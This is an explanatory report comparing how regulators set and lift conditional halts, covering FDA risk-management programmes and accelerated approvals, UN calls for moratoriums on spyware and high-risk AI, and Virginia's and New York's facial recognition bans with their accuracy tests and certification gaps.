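The FDA approves a REMS before anyone has tried it with that drug's patients, so at first it can only predict whether the REMS will be adequate. The statute requires the company to assess the results by 18 months, by three years, and in the seventh year after the REMS is approved. After three years, the FDA may drop further assessments if the serious risks "have been adequately identified and assessed and are being adequately managed".

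The best account of how the programme worked in practice is an unflattering audit, *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013), by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department. The FDA had approved 199 REMS between 2008 and 2011, of which 32 contained elements to assure safe use. The auditors examined the latest company assessments for 49 REMS, along with the FDA's reviews of them.

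| The FDA's finding | All 49 REMS | The 19 with elements to assure safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Met all goals | 7 | 1 |
| Did not meet all goals | 21 | 8 |
| FDA could not tell | 17 | 8 |
| FDA made no finding | 4 | 2 |

A REMS with several goals was counted as falling short if it missed any one of them, so the first row doesn't mean that 42 programmes failed to protect patients. The most common shortfall was that patients or doctors didn't know enough about the risks. Companies usually measured this with surveys, which the FDA considered weak evidence because the samples were often small or unrepresentative. It is more worrying that the FDA had reached no conclusion about whether 21 of the 49 programmes were meeting their goals, including ten of the 19 with the strictest conditions.

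In 23 of the 49 assessments, the company had left out something the FDA had asked for. One, for example, did not report how many pharmacies had lost their authorisation for breaking the rules. FDA reviewers recommended telling the company about the omission in only six of the 23 cases. The agency could not punish the omissions, because its assessment plans were requests without legal force. It could have punished the ten companies that submitted their assessments late, but it had taken no enforcement action over assessments since the programme began.

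Among REMS that had been assessed before, the FDA had identified 22 deficiencies that could weaken protection, and 19 of them remained at the next assessment. The FDA exceeded its 60-day review target for 28 of the 29 assessments subject to it, though the median review time was only 69 days. The law also required the agency to evaluate the strictest elements of at least one drug's REMS every year. By the end of 2011 it had done so once, for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects.

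The inspector general recommended that the FDA develop better measures than surveys, ask Congress for power to enforce its assessment plans, and consider removing a drug from the market if repeated changes to its REMS didn't work. The FDA accepted six of the seven recommendations. It said only that enforcement power deserved consideration if Congress reopened the law. It also warned that measuring the effect of a REMS would always be difficult. That warning is fair, because there is no comparison group if every patient in the country is in the programme.

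Since then, the law has changed to require every company assessment to cover each goal of the REMS, a duty that used to apply only to the strictest elements. But the FDA, which used to have to evaluate those elements every year, now has only a "periodic" duty to do so. Enforcement seems to have remained a weak point. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Needs 'More Streamlined' REMS Enforcement Authority, Inspector General Says* describes a later opioid audit that found the agency still needed a simpler way to punish simple violations.

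### Lifting conditions that have served their purpose

The FDA also has to decide when safeguards have become unnecessary. Clozapine is an antipsychotic for people with schizophrenia whom other drugs have not helped. It can destroy so many white blood cells that an ordinary infection becomes fatal. A REMS approved in 2015 replaced the manufacturers' separate registries and barred pharmacies from dispensing the drug until the programme had the patient's blood count.

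This condition worked as a small halt on every prescription because the default was to withhold the drug. If a result went missing because of a problem with a form or website, a patient with a good blood count could go without treatment. *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports testimony from doctors and patient groups that the programme's burdens sometimes caused life-threatening interruptions in treatment.

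The FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025) records that the agency began a full re-evaluation in 2023. It reviewed the literature and reports of side effects, and commissioned or joined studies that together covered 20 years, using data from Brigham and Women's Hospital, the veterans' health system and its own drug surveillance network. In November 2024 two advisory committees concluded that patients still needed blood tests but that the reporting and training requirements were no longer necessary. The agency stopped expecting compliance with the REMS on 24 February 2025 and formally removed it on 13 June.

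The FDA (2025) stressed that clozapine's risk is highest in the first months and never reaches zero, and it still recommends the tests. But it judged that doctors had come to understand the danger since the drug's approval in 1989, so a warning on the label would be enough. The evidence supports the claim that doctors understand the danger, but only data from after June 2025 can show whether they will test as often when pharmacies no longer require the results.

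Later that June the FDA removed the REMS for six CAR-T therapies, in which a laboratory alters a patient's own immune cells to attack a blood cancer. The treatment can cause a severe immune reaction and damage the nervous system. The REMS had required hospitals to be certified and to keep an antidote to the immune reaction on site. Much as it had for clozapine, the FDA reasoned that cancer specialists had learned to recognise and treat these reactions and that the label could carry the warnings. The decision relied more on specialists' experience than on published studies.

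The FDA can also loosen a condition without ending it. Lachman Consultants' *FDA Approved Modifications to iPLEDGE REMS Program for Isotretinoin Products* (2026) reports that the agency approved a lighter version of the isotretinoin programme on 9 February 2026, to take effect after 180 days. In November 2023 the agency had told manufacturers what to change, so the formal change can take more than two years even when the regulator wants to reduce a burden. In the meantime the FDA chose not to enforce some of the old requirements, as it had with clozapine.

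### Selling first and confirming later

A REMS deals with known dangers. To give patients access sooner, regulators also approve some drugs before they are sure of the benefit, on condition that the company confirms it in a later trial. In the United States this is called accelerated approval, and it applies to drugs for serious diseases. The company must first show an effect on a substitute measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life.

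Natalizumab entered the market this way in 2004, based on one year of results from two trials designed to last two years. The completed trials confirmed the benefit. After two years, 17% of patients on natalizumab alone had become more disabled, compared with 29% on placebo. But this confirmation came less than a year after approval because both trials were already well under way.

Confirmation took much longer for Makena, a hormone injection that the FDA approved in February 2011 for women who had already had one premature birth. In the supporting trial, 37% of women who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women, but its results were not available until March 2019. Once doctors in the United States could prescribe the drug, few of their patients wanted to risk receiving a placebo, so most of the participants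 came from Russia and Ukraine. The trial found no benefit. About 11% of women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and babies in the two groups did equally well.

Makena then stayed on sale for four more years. An advisory committee voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal in October 2019, and the FDA's drug centre proposed it a year later. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, arguing that the women in the confirmatory trial had a lower risk of premature birth than the American women who used the drug. The objection was reasonable, but it arose because the drug was sold before the trial had finished. The hearing took place in October 2022, and the committee voted 14 to 1 against the drug. The FDA ordered the withdrawal in April 2023, a month after the company offered to stop selling the drug.

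For twelve years, women received weekly injections that had not been shown to help their babies, and for the last four, a large trial had already suggested that they didn't. This happened largely because a drug with accelerated approval stays on the market while its benefit is disputed. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. The trial requirement probably matters more, because a trial that already has its patients doesn't have to recruit people who can get the drug from a pharmacy.

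The European Union tries to solve the same problem by making approval expire unless it is renewed. A conditional marketing authorisation is for drugs that address an unmet medical need, where the benefit of having the drug immediately outweighs the risk of incomplete data. It lasts one year. Each time the company applies for renewal, the European Medicines Agency reviews its progress on the missing studies.

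In principle, a drug with no confirming evidence should therefore drop off the market automatically, but its authorisation remains valid while the renewal is under review. The agency's experts first recommended against renewing Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in September 2023. The company asked them to re-examine their recommendation, and the European Commission, which has the final say, later sent the case back for another review. The Commission ended the authorisation in March 2025, more than ten years after the drug's approval and about eighteen months after the first negative opinion, compared with four years for Makena.

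Elevidys, a gene therapy for the same disease, raised the more urgent question of how quickly a regulator can stop a product already on sale. Duchenne mostly affects boys, who gradually lose the ability to walk and usually die young. The FDA granted Elevidys accelerated approval in June 2023 for children aged four and five, because it caused their muscles to make a shortened form of the protein they lack. The next large trial missed its main goal. A year after the first approval, Peter Marks, the director of the FDA's biologics centre, nevertheless overruled his reviewers and extended the approval to older patients, including those who could no longer walk.

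In March and June 2025 the manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, disclosed that two teenagers who could not walk had died of liver failure after treatment. On 15 June it stopped shipping the therapy for such patients. In July it became public that a man had died in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, which used a similar virus to deliver the gene. On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta declined, saying it saw no new safety problem in patients who could walk and would keep supplying them.

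The FDA's request had no legal force. The agency can suspend the licence of a biological product that endangers health, but it would have had to make a formal case and defend it if Sarepta objected. It also had power over Sarepta's other work. On the day of the request, it put the company's trials for another muscle disease on hold and revoked a designation that could have sped up the review of its future therapies. Three days later, Sarepta agreed to pause all shipments from the evening of 22 July. Nobody outside the company can be sure which pressure led it to agree, but it would need the agency's goodwill for every later product, and its share price had collapsed.

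The full pause lasted six days. On 28 July the FDA recommended resuming shipments of Elevidys for patients who could walk, after concluding that the therapy had not caused the recent death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil. That same week, the European Medicines Agency's experts advised against authorising Elevidys because the trial had not shown that it improved movement. In November the FDA restricted the American approval to patients aged four and over who could walk, added its strongest type of warning, for liver failure, and required Sarepta to study liver injury in about 200 patients.

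## The United Nations calls for moratoriums on high-risk AI and spyware

The FDA's request that Sarepta stop shipping Elevidys had no legal force, but the company needed the agency's approval for its later products. United Nations officials have even less leverage over the governments and companies they have asked to halt surveillance software and high-risk AI.

David Kaye, the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, called for a moratorium on surveillance software in June 2019. The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 member states, appoints special rapporteurs as independent experts to investigate a subject and report back. Michelle Bachelet, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on high-risk AI in September 2021. She ran the UN's human rights office (OHCHR), which the Council had asked for a report on how AI might affect privacy "without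 proper safeguards".

Neither of them could bind a state, and the Council did not have to adopt their recommendations. But both relied on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds the states that have ratified it to protect privacy and free expression. China, Kaye's clearest example of how intrusive facial recognition can become, has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

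### Kaye's terms for ending the spyware moratorium

*Surveillance and human rights* (2019), Kaye's report to the Human Rights Council, is mainly about tools that give a government secret access to someone's phone or computer. The best known is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. From 2015, journalists, politicians and UN investigators in Mexico received messages with links, and some of the messages showed detailed knowledge of the recipient. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, found that the links infected phones with Pegasus, which let the operator monitor the target remotely. Citizen Lab identified Pegasus targets in 45 countries.

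Kaye wrote that a system for controlling such tools "hardly exists". The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on exporting them, had 42 participating states but no means of enforcement, and it was meant to protect international security, not human rights. Victims could rarely get redress in court. One was an Ethiopian-born American in Maryland whose computer was infected with a commercial program that allegedly recorded his family's video calls and sent the data to Ethiopia. In 2017 a US appeals court ruled that he could not sue the Ethiopian government over the alleged surveillance.

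Kaye therefore asked for an immediate moratorium, though his terms for ending it vary within the report. He wrote that companies should stop selling and supporting the tools until they provide "convincing evidence" that they have adopted sufficient measures against abuse. Governments should stop granting export licences until there is convincing evidence either that the tools can be technically restricted to lawful purposes or that they will go only to countries where an independent court has to authorise each use. The broader formal recommendation asks states to halt the export, sale, transfer, use and servicing of these tools until "a human rights-compliant safeguards regime is in place".

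The technical restriction would be very hard to build, because the software would have to distinguish a drug trafficker from a journalist who investigates drug traffickers. The court requirement is more practical because an official can look up whether a country's law requires a warrant, but somebody still has to judge whether its courts are independent. The moratorium also covers only privately developed tools, so a government that writes its own spyware could keep using it.

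Kaye was more specific about companies, listing ten duties that include contracts that forbid abuse, a kill switch for misused software, regular audits with published findings, and a complaints procedure that can lead to compensation. An outsider could check several of these duties. He said a company should get no export licence unless it regularly demonstrated that it met its human rights responsibilities, which puts the burden of proof on the company, as drug law does.

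### Legality, necessity and proportionality

Both calls apply a test from human rights law. A state may interfere with someone's privacy only if a precise and public law allows it (legality) and the interference serves a legitimate aim, such as preventing serious crime. The interference must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work as well, and its harm must be proportionate to the aim. The rules for restricting free expression are similar, and Kaye stressed that the state must prove it has met them.

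Suppose the police want cameras at a railway station to compare every traveller's face with a list of wanted people. The legality test would require a published law specifying when they may do this and who can be on the list. Catching violent criminals is a legitimate aim. Necessity is harder to show, because officers with photographs, or a search of recorded footage after a crime, might work nearly as well.

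Proportionality depends partly on how many innocent people the system flags. Suppose 100,000 people pass through the station in a day, five of them wanted, and the system recognises four of the five. If it also wrongly matches one innocent traveller in a thousand, it will flag about 100 innocent people, and the police will question about 25 of them for every wanted person they find. The proportionality test doesn't specify how many would be too many. Two conscientious officials could apply it to the same figures and disagree, so as an adequacy standard it relies heavily on the certifier's judgement.

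Some measures fail the test however many safeguards a state adds. OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), the report behind Bachelet's call, gives the example of forcing telephone companies to keep everyone's communications data, which would be disproportionate. It also describes a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, which let authorities combine previously separate data on people's work, housing, education, benefits and health insurance. The government used it in poor and minority neighbourhoods. In 2020 a court stopped the system because it violated the right to privacy. A court can enforce the test by halting a system, with a judge as the certifier, but only after somebody has brought a case.

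### What Bachelet asked for

The 2021 recommendations contain a permanent ban, a general moratorium and a more detailed moratorium on biometric recognition, and press accounts easily conflate them.

The ban covers AI applications that "cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law". It has no end condition, because no safeguard could make these uses acceptable. The report's examples are government social scoring of citizens and systems that sort people into groups on discriminatory grounds.

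The general moratorium covers the sale and use of AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, "unless and until" there are adequate safeguards. The report defines neither "high risk" nor "adequate". It does list high-stakes areas where regulation should come first, including policing, welfare, employment, health care, education and finance. If the moratorium applied to every area on that list, it would cover software that ranks job applications as well as software that helps police find suspects.

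The report's discussion of regulation also sets a much stricter end condition. It recommends moratoriums on potentially high-risk technology "until it is ensured that their use cannot violate human rights". Almost any police technology can be misused, so a government that took this literally would never lift the halt. Under the "adequate safeguards" condition, it could lift the halt while some risk remained.

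It can also be unclear whether a technology belongs under the ban or the moratorium. According to the report, systems that claim to read emotions from faces lack a solid scientific basis, and police use of them could undermine the rights to liberty and a fair trial. If the systems don't work, safeguards can't help much, which suggests a ban. But the recommendations do not name emotion recognition.

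The biometric moratorium covers the remote recognition of people in public places, for example by their faces or the way they walk. It should last at least until the responsible authorities can demonstrate that they comply with privacy and data protection standards, and that the technology has no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. They must also carry out five recommendations from a 2020 United Nations report on technology and protests:

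- Assess the human rights risks before using the technology and for as long as they use it.
- Set up independent oversight, and consider requiring an independent body's permission before each use at a protest.
- Pass strict laws on collecting and keeping facial data.
- Tell the public about the purchase, the supplier and the accuracy of the tools.
- Require the same risk assessment from private suppliers.

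This is the most usable of the end conditions, since an auditor could test a system for accuracy and compare its error rates across groups. But nobody has said how high an error rate must be to count as significant, so the 0.1% in the railway example might pass or fail.

### Due diligence as evidence

Much of the evidence that safeguards are adequate would have to come from human rights due diligence, a process for finding, preventing and reducing harm that an organisation's activities could do to people's rights. The process is part of the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed in 2011. Bachelet asked both states and companies to apply it to AI.

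At the railway station, the police would start this process before buying anything. They would work out whom the cameras could harm, consult travellers and civil rights groups, have specialists assess the risks, and change the plan to reduce them. They would publish the results and keep monitoring the system once it was running. If they found no meaningful way to reduce a harm that was incompatible with human rights, they would have to give up that use of the cameras.

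Due diligence resembles the safety cases that some researchers want from AI developers, but it is more of a process than an argument for a specific conclusion. It has no set standard for passing, and the organisation that wants to use the system normally carries it out. Kaye harshly criticised how spyware companies conducted due diligence. One company, Hacking Team, said that an outside panel of experts reviewed its sales. Citizen Lab found that the panel was apparently a single law firm, and that the company did not always follow the firm's advice.

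Outside complaints have not made up for this. Campaigners complained to the British and German offices that handle disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, alleging that two firms, Gamma and Trovicor, had supplied surveillance products that Bahrain used against dissidents. The German office rejected the complaint against Trovicor because there was too little evidence that the company was present in Bahrain. The British office accepted the nearly identical complaint against Gamma and eventually made recommendations, but Kaye found no evidence that Gamma had followed them or even acknowledged the report.

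### Nobody to say when the halt ends

The table compares the three moratorium demands on the six elements that a conditional halt has to specify.

| Element | Spyware, 2019 | High-risk AI, 2021 | Remote biometric recognition, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Privately developed surveillance tools | "High risk" to human rights, undefined | Use in public spaces |
| Adequacy standard | Human rights-compliant safeguards, with ten duties for companies | "Adequate safeguards", undefined | Privacy compliance, no significant inaccuracy or discrimination, five further measures |
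| Evidence | "Convincing evidence", partly from companies | Due diligence, with no pass mark | A demonstration by the authorities, with no set method |
| Certifier | None named | None named | None named |
| Default | Halt continues | Halt continues | Halt continues |
| Consequence of going ahead | Remedies for victims; sanctions to back up refused licences | Remedies for victims | Remedies for victims |

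If a state adopted one of these moratoriums and then made no further decision, the halt would continue indefinitely. But until a state adopts one, sales and use continue.

The biggest gap is the lack of a certifier. Under the biometric moratorium, the responsible authorities must demonstrate that they comply, but the recommendation doesn't say to whom, so a police force could certify itself. The condition about independent permission doesn't prevent this, because it only asks states to consider requiring such permission. A government could consider the requirement, reject it, and still meet the condition.

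Kaye's report shows what can happen when nobody has this job. After an Amnesty International staff member received a message that researchers linked to Pegasus, Amnesty asked Israel's defence ministry to revoke NSO Group's export licence. The ministry's export agency refused to discuss its licensing policy or confirm that a licence existed, but said that the licences it issued to NSO Group were "consistent with international obligations". A government that can say this without showing any evidence could declare its safeguards adequate in the same way.

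A report addressed to every country can describe a suitable certifier, even though it can't appoint one in each country. The 2020 report on protests did this for new police weapons. It said an independent panel of experts from several fields should test the weapons before use, and that the panel should have a legal basis, work transparently, and have no direct commercial or law enforcement interests. Bachelet took five recommendations on facial recognition from that report, but not the recommendation for an independent panel.

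Kaye pointed to the private security industry, where companies can join an international association only if they accept its certification and audits. The association's 12-member board includes representatives of states, companies and civil society groups. He also praised Oakland, California, for requiring public notice and an approval process before the city buys surveillance technology. But he did not propose that an industry association or a local approval body should decide when the moratorium ends, and an industry association would have no authority over a company that never joined.

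### Restrictions on spyware companies instead of a moratorium

In 2021, two years after Kaye's report, the Human Rights Council had still not backed the moratorium, and the campaign network APC was urging it to "go further" and champion the call. In April 2022, Costa Rica became the first state to publicly support a moratorium, but it is not known as a seller of spyware, so its support was unlikely to take any product off the market. That August, OHCHR repeated the demand, asking for a halt to the use and sale of hacking tools until adequate safeguards were in place, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

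Larger states chose narrower measures. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put two Israeli companies, NSO Group and Candiru, on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them American technology. The listing made it harder for the companies to do business but did not forbid them to sell spyware to other governments.

In March 2023 President Biden signed an executive order barring federal agencies from making operational use of commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government. The order is much closer to a working conditional halt than Kaye's moratorium because it binds particular agencies, specifies what they must consider, and takes into account whether the vendor has removed the risk, for example by cancelling contracts with abusive customers. Its weakness is again the certifier,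 since an agency that wants the spyware also decides whether the risk is significant.

In February 2024, Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks among states, companies and campaigners about commercial hacking tools. The talks produced a voluntary code of practice for states in April 2025. The code allows for lawful government use of these tools. It therefore recommends oversight and responsible purchasing, whereas Kaye wanted sales to stop until oversight existed.

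It is hard to credit Kaye with any of these measures. In July 2021, after his 2019 report but before the American restrictions, journalists in several countries published a large investigation into Pegasus, which probably put more pressure on governments than his report did. The measures also did not end the problem. In April 2026 another special rapporteur, Gina Romero, found that pervasive digital surveillance is systematically undermining freedom of assembly and association, according to the summary in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report*.

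### AI after the 2021 call

Bachelet's call can't have caused the best-known halts and limits in her report, because they came before it. The Dutch ruling on welfare fraud dates from the year before. The European Commission had proposed restrictions on real-time biometric recognition in April 2021, and Bachelet welcomed such efforts. Later laws on facial recognition are therefore weak evidence that her call had an effect, unless a legislature or court cited it.

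There is better evidence that many governments kept buying and using AI. In May 2025, a UN working group on business and human rights reported on the purchase and use of AI. In *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells quotes the group's finding that states were largely buying and deploying AI systems "without adequate safeguards", such as human rights impact assessments. Four years earlier, Bachelet had used almost the same words when she said high-risk systems should stay out of use until adequate safeguards were in place.

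The working group also took a harder line on remote real-time facial recognition. In a statement on ReliefWeb, its members named it, along with mass surveillance and predictive policing, among the systems that are "fundamentally incompatible with human rights". In 2021 Bachelet had called for a moratorium on real-time facial recognition, so a government could in principle use it after meeting her conditions. The working group's wording leaves no such route, even for a police force that has improved its accuracy and oversight enough to meet those conditions.

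OHCHR published another report in June 2026, on what due diligence requires of states. The CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* lists recommendations that would fill some of the gaps left in 2021. States should require independent audits and monitor systems in real use, and supervisory authorities should be able to investigate and to order audits of high-risk systems. States should refrain from or prohibit any use whose risks can't be effectively mitigated.

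García Salamanca, in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, argues that the 2026 report effectively makes states prove that a deployment is safe, instead of making the people affected prove harm. States also can't plead ignorance of risks that the scientific literature already describes. But he points out that the report proposes no binding way to enforce this. For states that lack the will or the technical skill to assess the risks, it only recommends asking OHCHR for advice.

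The current High Commissioner, Volker Türk, has since extended the office's concern from surveillance and discrimination to the safety of the most advanced AI systems. In *HRC63*, his speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, Türk (2026) said he shared industry insiders' fear that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He called for "cast iron guarantees" of safety and security, independent verification, and agreed red lines among the countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains. He also promised to write to AI companies and urge them to reduce the risks within their control.

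An independent verifier would serve as the missing certifier, but Türk did not say who should do the verification or what it should cover. A cast-iron guarantee is an even higher standard than Bachelet's adequate safeguards, and no test of an AI model can provide one. Türk's political position is also not strong. Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) reports that he won his second term in July against opposition from Washington and Moscow, and the United States is home to most of the companies he would be writing to.

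### The case for a call that nobody has to obey

Defenders of such calls can argue that their main effect comes later, when courts and lawmakers use the wording. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, offers some support for this. Its resolution 78/213, from December 2023, took note of the human rights office's reports and recognised that some applications of new digital technologies are not compatible with human rights law. A March 2024 resolution, adopted without a vote, calls on states not to use AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with that law, which is very close to Bachelet's wording for the ban. The resolution also covers systems that pose undue risks to human rights, but it does not ask for a moratorium until safeguards are adequate.

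That difference makes sense because a government can support a ban on systems that are incompatible with human rights and then maintain that its own are compatible. A moratorium would require it to switch systems off before that question was settled.

UN experts can also influence a case directly. Philip Alston, then the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, submitted a brief to the Dutch court before it stopped the welfare fraud system. There is no proof that his brief decided the case, but it gave judges with the power to act an argument about a specific system. A general call for a moratorium can be useful in the same way if a claimant cites it and asks why the authorities have not shown that their system is accurate.

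Human rights due diligence shows that a voluntary UN standard can become law. The Guiding Principles were not binding in 2011, but in 2024 the European Union adopted a directive that made a form of due diligence compulsory for some large companies. This worked partly because the principles described steps that a company could carry out and a regulator could check. The biometric conditions from 2021 could plausibly develop in the same way, but the phrase "adequate safeguards" gives legislators much less detail to put into law.

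## Moratoriums on facial recognition in law and company policy

Several narrower halts on facial recognition were already in force when the UN's Michelle Bachelet called for a moratorium in September 2021. Amazon barred American police from using its system in June 2020. A British court ruled against South Wales Police in August 2020, and New York suspended the technology in schools that December. Virginia stopped most of its police from using it in July 2021. Unlike the UN's call, each of these measures bound specific users, and a specific body could allow them to resume.

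### Virginia's ban and the 98% test

Virginia's 2021 law, summarised in the Virginia Public Access Project's *Facial recognition technology* (2021), barred local and campus police from buying or deploying facial recognition unless a statute expressly authorised it. Forces that already used it had to stop after 1 July. The law set no accuracy standard for ending the halt, so the legislature would decide whether safeguards were adequate and could lift the ban for any reason.

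Police forces around Washington, D.C. shared a system for searching photographs, and its operators shut it down because of the new ban.

A year later the legislature let most police agencies use the technology again in certain circumstances, starting on 1 July 2022, according to AP's *Virginia lifts ban on police facial recognition technology* (2022). Republican victories in the November 2021 elections for governor and the lower house can't fully explain the change, because a Democratic senator sponsored the bill and Democrats still controlled the Senate.

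The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) replaced the ban with a list of conditions. The main one was accuracy in tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which regularly evaluates commercial algorithms. An algorithm had to achieve at least 98% true positives on one or more relevant sets of NIST photographs, with "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender. The state's Division of Purchases and Supply certified algorithms, and suppliers had to submit new NIST results every year. *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), by the Security Industry Association, a trade group whose members sell such products, described Virginia as the first state to require NIST testing for police systems.

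Other conditions limited how police could use an approved system. The law listed 14 permitted purposes, from identifying a suspect or a missing person to vetting undercover officers. Police could not track an identified person through a public place in real time or use a match to establish probable cause for a search or arrest warrant. Each force had to publish a policy and yearly figures on its searches. An operator who broke the rules committed a misdemeanour, and would lose their job after a second violation.

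These rules were new, but the technology didn't have to improve to meet the accuracy standard. In NIST's early 2021 tests, before the ban took effect, the best algorithms already found the right person in well over 99% of searches with good portraits.

### What a true positive rate leaves out

A true positive is a correct match between a person in a photograph and their record in the database. A system with a true positive rate of 98% misses two of every 100 photographed people who are in the database. The rate does not count false positives, in which the system matches someone to the wrong person.

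Suppose 50,000 people enter a stadium and 50 are on a police watchlist. A system with a true positive rate of 98% finds 49 of the 50. The number of people it wrongly flags depends on its false positive rate, for which Virginia's law set no limit.

| Chance that an innocent visitor sets off an alert | Wanted people found | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49 | 500 | 9% |
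| 1 in 1,000 | 49 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49 | 5 | 91% |

All three systems meet the 98% requirement. With the worst of them, officers would stop about ten innocent people for every wanted one.

Operators have some control over these errors because they can adjust the threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports two faces as a match. Raising it reduces false positives but makes the system miss more of the people it should find. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) measured this trade-off for NIST with a database of 12 million mugshots. With no threshold, the most accurate algorithms missed the right person in close to 0.1% of searches. When the threshold was high enough that only one in a thousand searches for people outside the database produced a false positive, the two best algorithms missed 3 to 5%, so neither would have reached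 a true positive rate of 98%. Algorithms have improved since then, but operators still face the same trade-off.

The Virginia Department of General Services' June directive, *Approved Facial Recognition Algorithms* (2025), gives two ways to qualify, one of which is to reach 98% on three sets of photographs in NIST's one-to-many tests, which search for one face among many. According to the heading of the approved list, these results used a threshold of zero and counted only the top candidate. With these settings, a system returns a candidate for every search, even when the person isn't in the database. Grother and colleagues explain that this is acceptable in investigations only because a human has to review the candidates.

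The other way to qualify is to reach 98% on five sets of photographs in one-to-one tests, where the system compares two pictures, as at a passport gate. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes a test of this kind with a threshold that allows one false match in 100,000 comparisons. That threshold is strict for a passport gate, but if police use it to compare a suspect's photograph with a million mugshots, they can expect about ten false matches. This estimate is rough because some algorithms don't search by making a million separate comparisons.

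The true positive rate can also be much lower in practice than in a test. In the 2021 tests, even the more accurate algorithms often failed in over 20% of searches with photographs from self-service kiosks, where faces were partly out of frame or tilted down. Virginia's law required the test photographs to be "relevant to the application", but an algorithm that qualified on mugshots could still do badly on a blurred image from a shop camera.

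The requirement of minimal variation between groups could in principle have covered false positives, because they are part of an algorithm's performance. NIST found in 2019 that most algorithms perform differently across demographic groups. Poor lighting of dark skin can make a system miss people. False positives can differ between groups even with excellent photographs, for instance because the training data included too few people from one group. NIST publishes several measures of these differences, such as the ratio between the results for the worst and best groups. Neither the law nor the directive specifies which measure to use or sets a limit for "minimal", so the purchasing office had to use its judgement.

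Official summaries could overstate the standard. The *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), written by the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council to train prosecutors and police, describes it as 98% "across all demographic groups". The enacted text requires 98% only on a relevant set of photographs, so a system could pass with a lower rate for one group if the purchasing office considered the difference minimal.

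Certification also applied only to the version NIST had tested. Virginia's State Police had a system whose algorithm updated automatically during maintenance. The 2025 directive therefore told police to confirm with the supplier that they were using the version that met the standard, which leaves much of the checking to the company selling the product.

Human review is the main protection against the false matches that remain, and it can fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken matches, as of March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Virginia's ban on using matches to justify warrants addresses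 this problem more directly than the 98% test.

### A permission that police hardly used

Virginia's 2022 law ordered a state report on how police had used the technology and how to improve it. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) had almost no data to draw on, because no department had reported any use in 2023 or 2024. The State Police had a system until March 2024 but reported never using it.

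The department then surveyed local and campus police and analysed answers from 154 forces. Three said they had used facial recognition after all. Two had withheld their figures to protect investigations, as the law allowed, and the third didn't know it had to report. So even the basic count was unreliable, though probably not far off.

Most of the other forces had never considered the technology. Asked why, 67 cited a lack of money, 37 cited a lack of staff and 57 gave no particular reason. Only eight cited difficulty complying with the state's policy or reporting rules. The conditions therefore don't seem to have deterred many forces directly, although some that cited a lack of money or staff may have been thinking partly of what compliance would require. The department made no recommendations, and nobody learned whether the safeguards worked.

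The law was due to expire on 1 July 2026, and the update for prosecutors lists no act from the 2026 session renewing it. By 17 July the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* once again showed the 2021 ban for campus police. The same expiry clause ended the permission for local police, so their ban should have returned too. The 2021 law never covered the State Police, so neither the ban nor the conditions now appear to apply to them.

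The ban thus returned without any finding against an approved system. This kind of expiry date makes the halt the default, so supporters of the technology must win another vote. But it works best when there is evidence to inform that vote, and here there was hardly any.

### New York's study and decision

New York's moratorium, which became law in December 2020, barred schools from buying or using biometric technology. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Update on the Commissioner of Education’s Determination* explains that the ban would last until at least 1 July 2022, and after that until the state's education commissioner authorised the technology. The law also required a state study to inform the commissioner's decision.

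The dispute had started in the Lockport school district, in the west of the state, after the district spent $1.4 million on a facial recognition system. Time reported that the district switched it on in January 2020 after meeting conditions set by state education officials, including that it keep students out of its database of potential threats. Parents challenged the system in court, and the district stopped using it later that year.

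Lockport had already met one standard for adequate safeguards when the legislature imposed a stricter halt. Leaving students off the watchlist made the system less likely to flag a child as a threat. But the cameras still had to scan students' faces to find anyone who was on the list, so the condition did little for parents who objected to the surveillance itself.

The state's technology office published its study in August 2023. Monica Wallace, who sponsored the moratorium, wrote in *Education Commissioner Right to Ban Facial Recognition Technology in Schools* that the study found that the risks far outweighed the benefits, and that the technology was expensive, unproven and prone to misidentifying children and people of colour. Wallace had a reason to welcome this result, but Time reported the same overall conclusion.

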